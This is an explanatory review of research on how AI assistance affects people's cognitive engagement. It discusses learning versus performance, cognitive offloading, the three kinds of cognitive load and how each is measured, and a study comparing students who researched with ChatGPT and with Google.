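# Measuring AI's effect on human cognitive engagement: cognitive load, ownership and Bloom's taxonomy

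## What does it mean for AI assistance to build or erode cognitive engagement?

Cognitive engagement is the mental work a person puts into understanding, judging and producing the content of a task. Since chatbots such as ChatGPT came into general use in late 2022, psychologists, education researchers and computer scientists have studied whether people using AI do more of this work, less of it, or a different kind. They mainly measure people's mental load during the task, how much people feel the result is theirs, and the level of thinking they show, often using Bloom's taxonomy, which ranks cognitive processes from remembering to creating. Their results conflict, partly because they have compared AI with different alternatives and taken measurements at different times.

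Suppose two students hand in equally good essays on carbon capture. One worked alone from the assigned reading and the other used a chatbot. Nobody can tell from the essays which student thought harder, or which will know more about carbon capture next week. The student who worked alone may have paraphrased the reading without thinking much about it. The other may have asked the chatbot why capture costs so much and checked its answers, or may have had it write the whole essay.

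Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 Middlebury College undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar technical topic and write an essay of about 500 words, some with access to AI and some without. A week later everyone wrote a second essay and took a test with no tools. Students who had the AI do the work for them wrote first essays that graders scored 1.50 standard deviations above those of the group without AI (a standard deviation is the typical spread of scores within a group). By the second essay, that lead had disappeared (−0.14). Students who used AI to explain concepts wrote first essays barely better than those of the group without AI (0.09), but scored 0.34 standard deviations higher on the test that followed and 0.24 higher a week later. The students chose how to use the tool, so the contrast may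 partly reflect what kind of student delegates an essay. Also, only 9 percent of the AI users, a handful of people, had the AI do the work for them.

### What engagement is not

Researchers often use the word "engagement" for measures of something only related to it. *From Dialogue to Task* (Zhuang, Bakharia and colleagues, 2026) objects that much work on AI in education relies on counts of interactions, user satisfaction or self-reported motivation. Message counts can mislead because a student may ask for the same answer ten times, or think hard before sending a single message. Zhuang and colleagues instead coded 829 student conversations with ICAP, a framework that sorts learners' visible behavior into four modes: Passive (taking material in), Active (selecting or repeating it), Constructive (adding ideas of one's own) and Interactive (building on a partner's ideas over several turns).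 When students were writing study materials for their classmates, deeper engagement in the chat was correlated with better finished work, regardless of how often the student returned from the chat to the task. The correlation doesn't show that deeper engagement improved the work, and a student who thinks hard but types little will look Passive under this coding.

Motivation, enjoyment, time and output quality are all poor measures of cognitive engagement. Motivation is the wish to do a task, and people can enjoy a task more while doing less of the work. They can also spend the same time on different work. In the Middlebury experiment, both groups studied for about 33 minutes, but students with AI access spent roughly five percentage points less of that time writing, and used most of the difference for reading and searching. Output quality is a poor measure for the reason the two essays illustrate.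 *When AI performs, what remains?* (Riva, La Rocca and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about a business strategy draft, which can be novel and useful whether the writer reworked the AI's proposals or accepted its first response.

Learning is the hardest concept to distinguish from engagement because the two often occur together. Engagement happens during the task, whereas learning is a lasting change that may follow. A person can struggle for an hour with a badly explained problem and retain very little.

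### Memory, performance and learning

Working memory holds and processes the information a person is thinking about. It has room for only a handful of unfamiliar items and loses them within seconds unless the person keeps attending to them. Cognitive load is the demand a task places on working memory. That demand can come from difficult material, clumsy presentation or the effort of building knowledge.

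Long-term memory has no comparable limit. It keeps facts, skills and experiences for years, though people cannot always retrieve them. Much of its usefulness comes from schemas, structures of knowledge that let a person handle many elements as one. A newcomer to gene editing has to keep track of the guide molecule, the protein that cuts the DNA, the target sequence and how the cell repairs the cut. A molecular biologist treats all four as a single familiar mechanism and has capacity left to consider whether it would work in a given tissue.

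People build schemas through mental work, so a tool that does that work for them could hinder learning. A tool could also help by handling routine tasks that take up working memory, but people don't automatically use the freed capacity to learn. Yan, Greiff and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing performance gains from learning when using generative AI*, cite a study in which students researched socio-scientific issues. Those who used ChatGPT reported a lower cognitive load than those who used a search engine, but showed weaker argumentation and reasoning.

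Memory researchers have long distinguished performance, which can be measured during or just after practice, from learning, the relatively permanent change that practice produces. They test learning through retention and transfer. Pan and Bjork (2020) define retention as the maintenance of knowledge and skills over weeks, months and years. Transfer is the ability to apply that knowledge and those skills in situations not met in training. The corresponding terms in studies of AI are assisted performance, the quality of work done with the tool, and unaided performance, what the person can do, recall or transfer without it afterwards.

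*Learning Versus Performance* (Soderstrom and Bjork, 2015) reviews decades of experiments in which performance did not match learning. Learning can take place without any improvement in performance. Rats that wandered a maze for ten days without reward learned it but had no reason to use what they had learned, so they kept making errors. Once the experimenters put food at the end, their error rate fell almost at once to that of rats fed from the start.

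People can also do better during practice but worse later, and this case matters more for AI. Rohrer and Taylor (2007), in *The Shuffling of Mathematics Practice Problems Boosts Learning*, taught students to find the volumes of several differently shaped objects. Students who practised one shape at a time solved more problems during practice than students who practised the shapes in mixed order, but the mixed group did far better on a test a week later. Reading can produce a similar reversal. People who read a passage twice recalled more of it after five minutes than people who read it once and then tried to recall it, but they recalled less after two days and after a week.

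Physical guidance is perhaps the closest parallel to an AI assistant. In a 1968 experiment that Soderstrom and Bjork describe, people learned to track a moving target with a joystick, some of them with another person guiding their movements. The guided group did better than the unguided group during training but worse six weeks later, when it retained no more than people who had only watched.

People may perform better with AI assistance while learning more, less or the same amount. This does not imply that help always harms learning, or that difficulty is good in itself. Contractor and Reyes found that access to AI raised test scores by 0.28 standard deviations immediately after the session and by 0.21 a week later, though the later estimate is less certain (p = .068).

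### Offloading

*Cognitive Offloading* (Risko and Gilbert, 2016) gives the standard account of how people use physical actions and external tools to make thinking easier. Examples include tilting one's head to make sense of a rotated picture and setting a phone reminder. Cognitive offloading is as old as tally marks, and it is mostly sensible because it frees attention for other tasks, as when a cook writes down quantities in order to concentrate on the sauce.

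People can hand over more of their thinking to a chatbot than to a search engine. Mittal, Blodgett and Liao (2026), in *Learning by Chatting?*, point out that search engines mainly spared people from storing facts in memory, since users remembered where to find a fact instead of the fact itself. Someone who asks a chatbot also hands over much of the selecting, comparing and summarising.

Whether handing a task to AI harms a person depends on what they would have gained by doing it themselves. Riva and colleagues distinguish offloading a task from offloading the practice that builds a skill. A historian who has an AI tool format a bibliography misses no practice that a historian needs, but a first-year student who has it construct the argument of an essay skips the exercise the teacher set. The same request can be either kind of offloading, depending on who makes it and what they are trying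 to learn.

### Built or eroded, compared with what?

"Builds" and "erodes" are comparative words, and a claim that uses them is incomplete until it names an alternative, a time and an ability.

The alternative to AI may be no help at all, a web search, a textbook or a teacher. Mittal and colleagues randomly assigned participants to learn about nutrition over eight days with either ChatGPT or Google Search, with Google's AI summaries switched off. The ChatGPT group scored lower on average, though the difference in total scores was not statistically significant (p = .069). At Middlebury, the students without AI could also use Google, but the AI group did better. These results conflict less than they seem to, because the Middlebury students had AI in addition to ordinary sources and a 35-minute time limit, whereas the ChatGPT group in the nutrition study had to use it in place of a search engine,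 for at least ten minutes a day.

Many experiments don't make clear what AI assistance is being compared with. *Color Me Confounded* (Lawson, Martella and colleagues, 2026) examined the 63 comparisons behind a widely cited 2025 meta-analysis (a pooled analysis of earlier studies) by Deng and colleagues. Only six clearly gave the ChatGPT group and the comparison group similar teaching methods, equal practice with the kind of test used, and equal study time. Twenty plainly failed on at least one of these, and for the other 37 the original researchers had reported too little to judge. Typically, in a flawed comparison, one group solves problems with ChatGPT while the other gets no help. If the ChatGPT group then does better, the cause may be ChatGPT or simply having help. *ChatGPT in education* (Weidlich, Gašević and colleagues, 2025) concludes that nobody can yet confidently credit such gains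 to ChatGPT itself.

The answer also depends on when researchers measure. They can measure engagement or assisted performance during the task, but to measure retention they need to test people later, such as after a week. Most of the evidence that Riva and colleagues reviewed covers minutes to weeks, so claims about how years of AI use affect people are still largely extrapolation.

A student who writes about carbon capture with AI assistance may learn more about the topic but get less practice at composing a paragraph. AI assistance can erode a skill only if the person already has it. Riva and colleagues call the loss of an existing competence "deskilling" and the failure to acquire one "never-skilling". A study of experienced professionals can detect deskilling but not never-skilling.

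### Three families of measure

Effort ratings and physical signals such as EEG (a recording of the brain's electrical activity from the scalp) measure cognitive load during a task. They can indicate how demanding the work was, but not whether the effort went into the content or had any lasting effect.

Researchers measure ownership after the work is done. They ask people about psychological ownership (the feeling that a text or program is "mine") or authorship attribution (the person's statement of who deserves the credit). From the answers, researchers can learn how people relate to the result, but they can't establish who did the thinking.

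The last family grades the outcome by level of thinking, commonly using the six categories of the revised Bloom's taxonomy: remember, understand, apply, analyse, evaluate and create. Mittal and colleagues, for example, moved from multiple-choice questions about nutrition facts to the design of a three-day meal plan. Such a test can show which kinds of question a person can answer, but if they can still use the AI during the test, it can't separate their analysis from the AI's.

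Asking people how much they learned is a poor substitute for measuring it. The Middlebury students who had worked without AI guessed that AI would have added 25.5 percentage points to their final test score, but the actual effect was 3.9 points.

### Designs and effect sizes

People who choose to use AI differ from people who avoid it in interest, skill, haste and much else. Random assignment lets chance decide who gets the tool, so any other differences between the groups are due to luck. But it isolates only the effect of what the researchers randomise. Contractor and Reyes randomised permission to use AI, and about 70 percent of the students who had permission used it. Their estimate of 0.28 is therefore the effect of access. They estimate the effect of use at 0.41.

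A between-subjects study compares groups of people who each experience one condition, while a within-subject study compares the same people across every condition. Riva and colleagues describe a within-subject crossover trial in which 194 physics students took one lesson with an AI tutor and another in an active-learning class. Within-subject studies need fewer participants because differences between people largely cancel out. However, they risk carry-over, where what someone learns or gets used to in one condition affects the next.

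To compare results from different tests, researchers divide the difference between two group means by the spread of scores. Hedges' g does this with the pooled standard deviation s of both groups and a small correction for sample size, where N is the total number of people:

g = (M₁ − M₂) / s × (1 − 3 / (4N − 9))

In a hypothetical test, 20 students with AI average 74 points and 20 without it average 68, with a standard deviation of 12 in both groups. The uncorrected effect size is 6/12 = 0.50, and multiplying it by the small-sample correction, 1 − 3/151 = 0.98, gives a Hedges' g of 0.49. If scores follow a bell curve, the average student in the AI group scores higher than about 69 percent of the other group. But with only 40 students, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about −0.1 to 1.1, so the data are consistent with both no effect and a very large one.

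The Middlebury figures are similar to g but are scaled by the spread of the comparison group alone. Contractor and Reyes cite a median effect of 0.10 across 747 randomised trials of educational programmes with standardised tests. The pooled estimates for ChatGPT are much larger. Deng and colleagues reported g = 0.70. Wang and Fan, in another 2025 meta-analysis, reported 0.87 for learning performance, but the paper was retracted in April 2026 after its editors lost confidence in the analysis. *Adjusting for Publication Bias Reveals No Evidence for the Effect of ChatGPT* reanalysed Wang and Fan's data, allowing for the fact that positive results are published more easily than null ones, and found no evidence of an effect. Contractor and Reyes pooled 14 experiments on AI and learning, excluding their own, and found an average effect of 0.19. These averages cover different sets of studies and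 do not all measure the same thing. Lawson and colleagues found that in seven of the comparisons behind the 0.70, the students still had ChatGPT during the final test.

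## What are the three kinds of cognitive load, and can they be measured separately?

Many studies of people working with AI describe mental load using cognitive load theory, which the educational psychologist John Sweller developed in the 1980s to guide teaching. The theory sorts demands on working memory by source. Intrinsic load comes from the difficulty of the material, given what the person already knows. Extraneous load comes from how a lesson or tool presents the material, and does not help learning. Germane load is the effort of building lasting knowledge, though researchers dispute whether it is a separate kind.

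The source of the load matters because a drop in total load can be good or bad for learning. A chatbot may have spared a student the effort of deciphering a confusing handout, or the reasoning that would have built schemas.

### From problem solving to three loads

Sweller wanted to explain how students could solve practice problems and still learn little from them. In *Cognitive Architecture and Instructional Design*, Sweller, van Merrienboer and Paas (2019) give the example of a problem in which students must find how far a car travels in one minute if it accelerates uniformly from rest to 2 kilometres per minute. A beginner usually works backwards from the goal, a strategy called means-ends analysis. She looks for a formula that contains distance, finds that she first needs the average speed, works that out (1 kilometre per minute) and uses it to calculate the distance (1 kilometre). Meanwhile,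 she has to keep in mind what she knows, what she wants to find, the gap between them and the formulas that might close it. She gets the right answer but has little capacity left for noticing how speed, time and distance relate in general.

If the teacher instead tells the student to calculate as many variables as she can, she has no goal to work back from and can apply whichever formula fits. Sweller and Levine reported the benefits of such "goal-free" problems in 1982, and Sweller published the first full account of cognitive load theory in 1988.

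The early theory had only two kinds of load, which Young and Sewell (2015), in *Applying cognitive load theory to medical education*, describe as the load essential to a task and the load that is not. Sweller, van Merriënboer and Paas set out the three-part division in 1998. They added germane load to cover the mental work of building schemas, which takes up working memory but which a teacher would want to encourage. The total was then a sum:

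total load = intrinsic + extraneous + germane

If the three loads together exceeded working memory capacity, learning would suffer. Teachers were therefore supposed to cut extraneous load and encourage students to use the freed capacity for germane load.

### Element interactivity

Intrinsic load depends on element interactivity, the number of elements a person has to consider together because they make sense only in relation to one another. An element can be any concept or procedure that someone has learned or needs to learn. *What does germane load mean?* (2014) gives a list of chemical symbols as an example of low interactivity. The list may be long, but a student can learn the symbol for iron without thinking about the symbol for copper.

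*Development and Validation of Two Instruments Measuring Intrinsic, Extraneous, and Germane Cognitive Load* (Klepsch, Schmitz and Seufert, 2017) used puzzles about weekdays to vary interactivity. In an easy one, the day after tomorrow is Saturday, and the solver has to name yesterday. Today must be Thursday, so yesterday was Wednesday. In a harder one, three days after yesterday is Friday, and the solver has to name the day five days before tomorrow. Three days after yesterday is two days from now, so today is Wednesday. Five days before tomorrow is four days ago, which was Saturday. Both puzzles use only the names of the days and some counting, but in the harder one the solver has to combine two offsets to find today, remember the result, and then combine two more.

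Because schemas combine elements, someone who has done dozens of these puzzles may read "three days after yesterday" directly as "in two days" and have less to keep track of. Sweller and colleagues therefore argue that researchers can't work out intrinsic load without knowing who is reading the material.

Counting a task's elements doesn't fully explain its difficulty. De Jong (2009), in *Cognitive load theory, educational research, and instructional design*, cites an experiment with the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which players move discs between pegs. Children found it considerably harder to finish with discs on every peg than with all the discs on one, although both versions took the same number of moves.

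### Why the same help can aid a novice and hinder an expert

In 1985 Sweller and Cooper reported that algebra students could learn more by studying solved problems than by solving equivalent problems themselves, which is called the worked-example effect. Suppose a textbook solves 3(x − 2) = 12 by dividing both sides by 3 to get x − 2 = 4, then adding 2 to get x = 6. A beginner who reads the solution doesn't have to search for the next move and can concentrate on why each step is allowed.

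A student who already knows how to solve such equations gains nothing from the printed steps, but she may still use working memory to read them and check them against her own method. Sweller and colleagues describe an expertise-reversal effect, in which the advantage of worked examples shrinks as students learn more, then disappears, and can eventually become a disadvantage. Solving problems is more useful for a student who knows the basics, so they recommend moving gradually from full solutions to partly completed ones and then to ordinary problems.

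The advantage of worked examples can also reverse depending on the material. Chen and colleagues found the usual advantage when students learned to solve complex mathematical problems. When students only had to learn definitions, those who produced the answer themselves learned more than those who were shown it. The definitions had few enough elements that students didn't need the help, and those who were shown the answer missed the practice of producing it.

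These effects are a reason to expect that the same AI explanation will help some people and hold others back. The effects also depend on how people use a solution, so a chatbot's complete answer serves as a worked example only if they study it. Students often skim worked examples, and those who do may learn little from them. Several studies found that students learned more when prompted to explain the steps to themselves, as long as this didn't overload them.

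### From a third load to a use of resources

The 1998 sum of the three loads wrongly predicted that people wouldn't report a lower overall load after a redesign that helped them learn, which they did in numerous experiments. The prediction follows from adding the loads together. Suppose, in arbitrary units, that a lesson imposes an intrinsic load of 4 and an extraneous load of 4, and that a student puts 2 units of effort into building schemas (the germane load), for a total of 10. If a clearer layout cuts the extraneous load to 1 and the student puts the 3 freed units into schemas, germane load rises to 5 and the total is still 10.

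Sweller and colleagues therefore removed germane load from the sum. The total is now intrinsic plus extraneous load, so the redesign in the example cuts it from 8 to 5. "Germane" now refers to the working-memory resources a person devotes to intrinsic load. Extraneous load does harm by competing for those resources. If a student has room for 10 units and faces an intrinsic load of 6 and an extraneous load of 6, the extraneous load leaves only 4 units for material that needs 6.

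Defined this way, germane load is close to cognitive engagement. But the amount of remaining capacity can explain learning only if people are motivated to use that capacity on the material.

Some research on AI design still uses the older idea of germane load. *AI as Extraherics* (Yatani, Sramek and Yang, 2024) proposes AI tools that ask users questions or offer other perspectives instead of giving direct answers, with the stated aim of increasing germane load. Under the revised theory, a designer can't add germane load directly. A good question might lead a writer to think harder about the argument she already has. It might also introduce a new consideration, which would make the task more complex and raise its intrinsic load. A badly timed question would add extraneous load. The proposal may still be sound, but anyone testing it would need to know which of these effects to look for.

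### Can the theory explain any result?

De Jong objects that researchers often decide which kind of load was involved only after seeing the results. In one line of research, students who practised on problems with varied surface stories reported a higher load and did better on later tests of transfer than students whose problems had similar stories. The 1998 paper concluded that the additional load must have been germane. But when another group taught people to find faults in a distillery system, varied practice improved transfer without raising the reported load.

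The same difficulty arises when learning gets worse. Stull and Mayer found that students who drew their own diagrams to organise a text did worse than students who received finished diagrams, and they blamed extraneous load. De Jong points out that drawing the diagrams may have been schema-building work, but too much of it. Kalyuga had suggested that germane load which overwhelms a learner becomes, in effect, extraneous, but this makes germane load good by definition. If researchers call load germane whenever learning improves and extraneous whenever it declines, no result could count against the theory.

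Defenders of cognitive load theory answer that they do make predictions in advance. Sweller and colleagues stress that most of their evidence comes from randomised experiments, and that negative results have led them to change the theory. For example, germane load was revised after ratings contradicted a prediction based on the old sum of the three loads. Researchers can also test the expertise-reversal effect by measuring students' knowledge before a lesson and predicting who will benefit from a worked example.

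This is a reasonable defence of the theory's advice on teaching, but a weaker defence of its explanation in terms of load. Sweller and colleagues acknowledge that many of the early experiments didn't directly compare cognitive load. The researchers predicted that a technique would improve learning, found that it did, and took the result as support for the theory, though the improvement could have had other causes. Sweller and colleagues have also changed which kind of load they use to explain some effects, and now attribute the benefit of varied practice to a change in intrinsic load. In *Beyond Cognitive Load Theory*, Sortwell, Gkintoni and colleagues (2026) ask whether such revisions have refined the theory or merely compensated for problems it hasn't solved.

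Researchers could answer much of the objection if they could measure each kind of load independently of how much people learned.

### Rating mental effort

The most popular instrument is a single question that Fred Paas introduced in 1992. After a task, people rate how much mental effort they invested on a nine-point scale from "very, very low mental effort" to "very, very high mental effort". The method assumes that people can notice how hard they are thinking and express it as a number.

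Sweller and colleagues, who include Paas, consider the scale reliable and sensitive to small differences, and cite comparisons in which it performed as well as physiological measures. But Klepsch and colleagues argue that with only one item, a researcher can't tell how much of the variation in the answers is real and how much is random error.

Timing also affects the ratings. When people gave one rating at the end of a learning phase, it was always higher than the average of the ratings they gave after each task. The end rating may reflect fatigue, or people may remember the hardest parts best. Two studies that report "mental effort" may therefore not be comparable if participants gave ratings after every task in one and only at the end in the other.

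Many researchers have also changed the question, with some asking how difficult the task was instead of how much effort the person invested. The answers can differ. A student who gives up on a hard proof after a minute has found it very difficult but invested very little effort. This matters for studies of AI because someone who delegates an entire assignment may rate it as easy, or as requiring little effort, for reasons unrelated to how well the tool explains things.

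The effort item gives a rating of overall load and can't separate its sources. Some researchers have tried to infer the source by comparing effort with performance, treating high effort with poor results as a sign of extraneous load. Klepsch and colleagues call this reasoning circular. Hard material could also produce high effort and poor results.

The NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), published by Sandra Hart and Lowell Staveland in 1988, has people rate six things: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, their own performance, effort and frustration. Researchers average the ratings, sometimes after weighting them by importance. Averaging reduces the effect of random error in any one rating, but it also mixes mental work with things such as frustration. A tool could therefore lower the score by making people feel better about a task that requires just as much thought. Using the index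 to measure cognitive load also assumes that workload is a suitable stand-in for it. Leppink, Paas and colleagues (2013), in *Development of an instrument for measuring different types of cognitive load*, consider it unclear whether the two are the same.

Gerjets and colleagues adapted the NASA-TLX for computer-based lessons. They asked one question about the demands of the task to measure intrinsic load, one about the effort of understanding the content to measure germane load, and one about the effort of navigating the learning environment to measure extraneous load. Using a single question for each load gave them the same problem with random error as Paas. The demands of a task are also hard to separate from the effort of understanding it, since a difficult text usually takes effort to understand. Klepsch and colleagues complain that researchers who modify the NASA-TLX in this way don't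 always document their wording well, which makes their results hard to compare.

### The efficiency formula

In 1993 Paas and van Merriënboer proposed a way to combine effort with performance:

E = (zP − zM) / √2

Here zP is standardised performance and zM is standardised mental effort, each measured in standard deviations above or below the average for the people in the study. E is positive when people perform better than their effort would suggest and negative when they perform worse. The √2 is there because, on a graph with effort along the bottom and performance up the side, E is the shortest distance from a group's position to the diagonal line where the two are equal.

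Suppose a group works with AI and reports effort of −0.4, a little below average. The group's work with the tool scores +0.6, so its efficiency is

E = (0.6 − (−0.4)) / √2 = 1.0 / 1.41 = 0.71

The same people then take a test without the tool and score −0.4. With that score,

E = (−0.4 − (−0.4)) / √2 = 0

The AI condition looks very efficient if the researcher calculates efficiency from assisted performance, but only average if the researcher uses unaided performance, even though the participants and their effort are the same. The higher figure may be right for an employer who wants a report by noon, but a teacher who wants students to be able to write such a report should use the lower one.

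In both calculations above, the effort rating refers to the work done with AI. If the researcher instead asked about effort during the final test, the formula would measure how easily people can now perform without help, rather than how much they learned for the effort they put in.

A score of zero is also ambiguous. A group that worked very hard and did very well gets the same score as a group that hardly tried and did badly, if each group's effort and performance are equally far from the average. The formula also counts effort only against a group, although someone studying cognitive engagement may want to preserve effort. A loss of engagement could therefore look like an improvement in a study that reports only efficiency. In 2005, Paas and colleagues themselves proposed a different measure, "task involvement", which is high when people combine high effort with high performance.

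### Questionnaires for separate loads

Researchers have written questionnaires to measure the loads separately, with several items for each load. Leppink and colleagues tested ten items, each rated from 0 to 10, in statistics lectures at a Dutch university. Klepsch and colleagues wrote a shorter questionnaire for use in any subject and tested it on German students, who rated each item from 1 to 7. Both questionnaires rely on people being able to tell whether a task was hard because of its content or its presentation.

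The reliability figures below are Cronbach's alphas, which indicate how consistently people answer items meant to measure the same thing. The maximum is 1, and researchers usually consider 0.7 or more acceptable.

| Load | Leppink and colleagues: sample wording | Alpha in four lectures | Klepsch and colleagues: sample wording | Average alpha, revised version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic | the topics were "very complex" | 0.81–0.88 | "This task was very complex" | 0.81 |
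| Extraneous | the explanations were "very unclear" | 0.75–0.85 | "it was exhausting to find the important information" | 0.86 |
| Germane | the activity "really enhanced my understanding" | 0.82–0.93 | made an effort "to understand the overall context" | 0.85 (two items) |

High consistency doesn't establish construct validity, the degree to which an instrument measures what it is named after. For example, people who agree with the germane item in the Leppink questionnaire that a lecture "really enhanced my understanding" are reporting that they learned something, but they may have learned it without much effort from an excellent speaker. Someone who struggled for two hours and understood nothing could truthfully answer zero, and would then score lower despite having made more effort.

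The data also suggest that students didn't treat "I learned a lot" and "I tried hard" as the same statement. In an experiment with 58 first-year students, the four germane items had an alpha of 0.94 at the first measurement. When Leppink and colleagues added a question about how much the students had concentrated, alpha fell to 0.83, and adding Paas's effort question as well lowered it to 0.74. The same pattern appeared at the three later measurements. Students who gave higher germane ratings after the final test did somewhat better on it, but the evidence was limited, and they may have based their ratings partly on how they thought the test had gone.

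The evidence for the other two scales, intrinsic and extraneous load, is better. In the same experiment, students studied a probability problem both in words and in unfamiliar notation. Those who saw the notation first rated its extraneous load at 4.68 on average, while those who had already read the explanation in words rated it at 2.24. Students with more prior knowledge reported lower intrinsic load, as the theory predicts.

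Even so, the relations between the scales changed from one lecture to another. In a lecture on analysis of variance, students who found the material more complex tended to report learning more (a correlation of 0.33), but in a lecture on logistic regression they tended to report learning less (−0.36). This change doesn't invalidate the instrument, because a moderately hard topic may challenge students while a very hard one overwhelms them. But researchers can't assume that a higher intrinsic load score means more, or less, productive work.

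In 2013 Leppink and colleagues thought two kinds of load might not be enough, because the answers consistently fell into three groups, but they soon changed their view. *Effects of pairs of problems and examples on task performance* (Leppink, Paas and colleagues, 2014) added questions that asked explicitly about invested effort. The answers again fell into three groups, in language learning as well as statistics. But according to Klepsch and colleagues, the germane items did not correlate positively with learning outcomes, and the old germane items did not correlate substantially with the new one about effort. The 2014 paper supports the revised theory, in which germane load is a use of resources, and concludes that the questionnaire could help researchers distinguish intrinsic from extraneous load.

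Klepsch and colleagues also had trouble measuring germane load. They first compared 49 students who answered ordinary questions with 48 who had a half-hour introduction to the theory and then rated each load by name. Both groups rated 24 tasks and learning scenarios, some designed to encourage deeper processing. The trained students rated germane load at 5.15 for scenarios that encouraged such processing and 2.57 for those that didn't. The untrained students gave almost the same ratings to both, 4.88 and 4.68. To measure germane load, the researchers had asked the untrained students whether they had to engage themselves and think intensively, which people can do for many reasons, including a confusing task.

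The researchers then wrote new items about trying to understand the material correctly and as a whole. Scores on these items differed only modestly between tasks with high and low germane load (3.75 against 3.44, an effect of 0.35 standard deviations). The differences for intrinsic and extraneous load were larger, at 0.73 and 0.94 standard deviations. The new items come closer to measuring engagement than questions about how much people learned. However, they record intentions, and students may be reluctant to admit that they weren't trying to understand.

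Klepsch and colleagues also compared a model with three related loads to a two-load model that grouped germane with intrinsic load, and found that both fitted the answers almost equally well. They preferred the three-load model because it was statistically simpler, but accepted that the results supported both theories. A closer fit would not have settled the dispute, because people can give different answers to questions about difficulty, clarity and effort even if working memory does not contain three separate loads.

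### Secondary tasks and bodily signals

Some researchers measure cognitive load by giving people a second task instead of a questionnaire. A student might tap a steady rhythm with one foot while reading, or press a button whenever a signal appears. The method assumes that both tasks draw on the same limited working memory, so if the reading takes up more of it, the rhythm should become less regular or the reactions slower. This method can track changes in load throughout a lesson, and the foot-tapping version has detected differences between lessons that researchers expected to impose different loads. But the tapping itself adds load and may interfere with learning. It also disturbs people with a large working memory less than others, so researchers should measure working memory capacity too. Secondary tasks differ too much for a single reliability figure to apply to all of them.

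Physiological methods don't interrupt the main task, although the equipment can be intrusive. Eye-trackers record pupil size, which tends to increase during mental effort. Pupils also respond to light, so researchers have to keep the brightness of the screen and the room constant. Van Gerven and colleagues found that pupils widened with cognitive load in young adults but not in older ones. Comparing the pupil sizes of younger and older users of an AI tool could therefore give a misleading picture of their cognitive load.

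Heart-rate variability is the variation in the time between heartbeats, which researchers record with electrodes or a wearable sensor. They assume that mental effort changes how the nervous system regulates the heart. *Heart Rate and Heart Rate Variability Correlate with Clinical Reasoning Performance* links heart rate and its variability to how well clinicians reasoned and to the load they reported. But the heart also responds to stress and movement, so a worried person's readings may resemble those of someone thinking hard.

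Researchers interpret changes in the strength of particular EEG rhythms as changes in load. Antonenko and Niederhauser found that several EEG features varied as they had predicted when students read linked web-style texts. To interpret such changes, researchers must already know how the tasks differ. If EEG recordings differ between people who write with a chatbot and people who write alone, researchers can't tell from the signal alone whether the chatbot spared its users a tedious search or the thinking that the exercise was meant to provoke.

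Klepsch and colleagues conclude that neither secondary tasks nor physiological signals can identify which kind of load a person is experiencing. Combining methods may partly solve this problem. DeLeeuw and Mayer reported in 2008 that reaction times on a secondary task were most sensitive to redundant text, a source of extraneous load. Effort ratings during the lesson were most sensitive to sentence complexity, a source of intrinsic load, and difficulty ratings afterwards were most closely related to how well people transferred what they had learned. If that pattern held for other tasks, researchers could use differences between the measures as evidence about the source of load. It would also mean that two studies of the same AI tool could reach different conclusions only because one used reaction times and the other used ratings.

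### Load shared between a person and an AI

In their review *Overloaded minds and machines*, Wang, Liu and colleagues, including Paas (2026), extend cognitive load theory to people and AI systems working together. They compare the limits of human working memory with those of an AI model's context window, the amount of text the model can take into account at once. Both people and AI models can manage more by grouping information into larger units, but only people can monitor and regulate their own thinking. The researchers propose a theoretical model, "bounded agent complementarity", in which a person and an AI system continually shift work between them so that neither becomes overloaded. They suggest uses in education, medicine and aviation, and derive predictions that experiments could test.

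Research on human groups suggests when such sharing might help. Kirschner and colleagues found that people learned more efficiently in groups when a task's load was high, because the members could divide the information between them. When the load was low, they learned more efficiently alone, because the effort of communicating outweighed the benefit. Writing prompts and checking answers may require similar effort from someone who uses AI for an easy task.

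Sharing the load is harder when the aim is to learn. In a classroom, the system would have to take over extraneous work but leave the student enough intrinsic work to build schemas. To do this during a lesson, it would need a continuous measure that separates the two kinds of load. Pupil size and EEG can be measured continuously but reflect only overall load, and students can fill in the questionnaires that come closest to separating the loads only after they stop working.

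## Which kinds of load does AI assistance reduce?

In spring 2023, Stadler, Bannert and Sailer (2024), in *Cognitive ease at a cost*, asked 91 students at a German university to advise a fictional friend on whether sunscreen with mineral nanoparticles was safe. The researchers randomly assigned each student to research the question with either Google or ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5. After exactly 20 minutes, the students rated their cognitive load on the questionnaire by Klepsch and colleagues. They then wrote the friend a recommendation with reasons, without any notes.

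| Measure | Google (47 students) | ChatGPT (44 students) | Share of variation the tool accounts for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraneous load (1–7) | 3.96 | 3.00 | 9% |
| Intrinsic load (1–7) | 4.43 | 3.16 | 15% |
| Germane load (1–7) | 4.79 | 3.14 | 27% |
| Relevant points in the justification (0–7) | 1.87 | 1.20 | 11% |

The ChatGPT users reported less load of every kind, and the gap was widest for germane load. Their justifications for their advice also scored lower. The score counts how many of seven relevant points a student made, such as that a coating can make the particles safer or that people might inhale them from a spray. No student made more than four. The score measures how much of the topic a student covered, so a student who argued one point very well would still get a 1.

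Stadler and colleagues had also expected the ChatGPT users to agree with one another more, because a chatbot gives one answer while a search engine gives a page of links. But the spread of recommendations did not differ significantly between the groups: 28 of the 44 ChatGPT users and 24 of the 47 Google users recommended the sunscreen.

The researchers think the justifications were weaker because ChatGPT spared students the work of sorting through websites, and with it the work of connecting what they found. To test this, they split the tool's effect on the justifications into a part that ran through germane load and a remainder. Only the first part was statistically significant, so they concluded that germane load fully explained the effect. But the remainder was the larger estimate (0.19 against 0.15), and it could easily be real despite missing significance in a sample of 91 students.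 The researchers also randomised the tool but not germane load, so students who read more about nanoparticles might have reported more germane load and remembered more points without one causing the other.

It's also doubtful that the three ratings measured three different things. One germane item was about whether it was "difficult to connect the central content", and a student could agree because she was thinking hard or because she was lost. The intrinsic ratings are puzzling too, because both groups researched the same question and knew about equally little about nanotechnology, so the theory would predict similar intrinsic load. ChatGPT may have given its users simpler material, with fewer conflicting claims to reconcile. Or they may have found the whole task easy and given every item a low rating. They might have needed much less than the 20 minutes they had to spend, so some may have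 been rating a task they had already finished.

The safest conclusion is that ChatGPT made the research easier overall and that its users had less to say afterward. The comparison between ChatGPT and search engines is now out of date, because search engines include AI answers and chatbots search the web.

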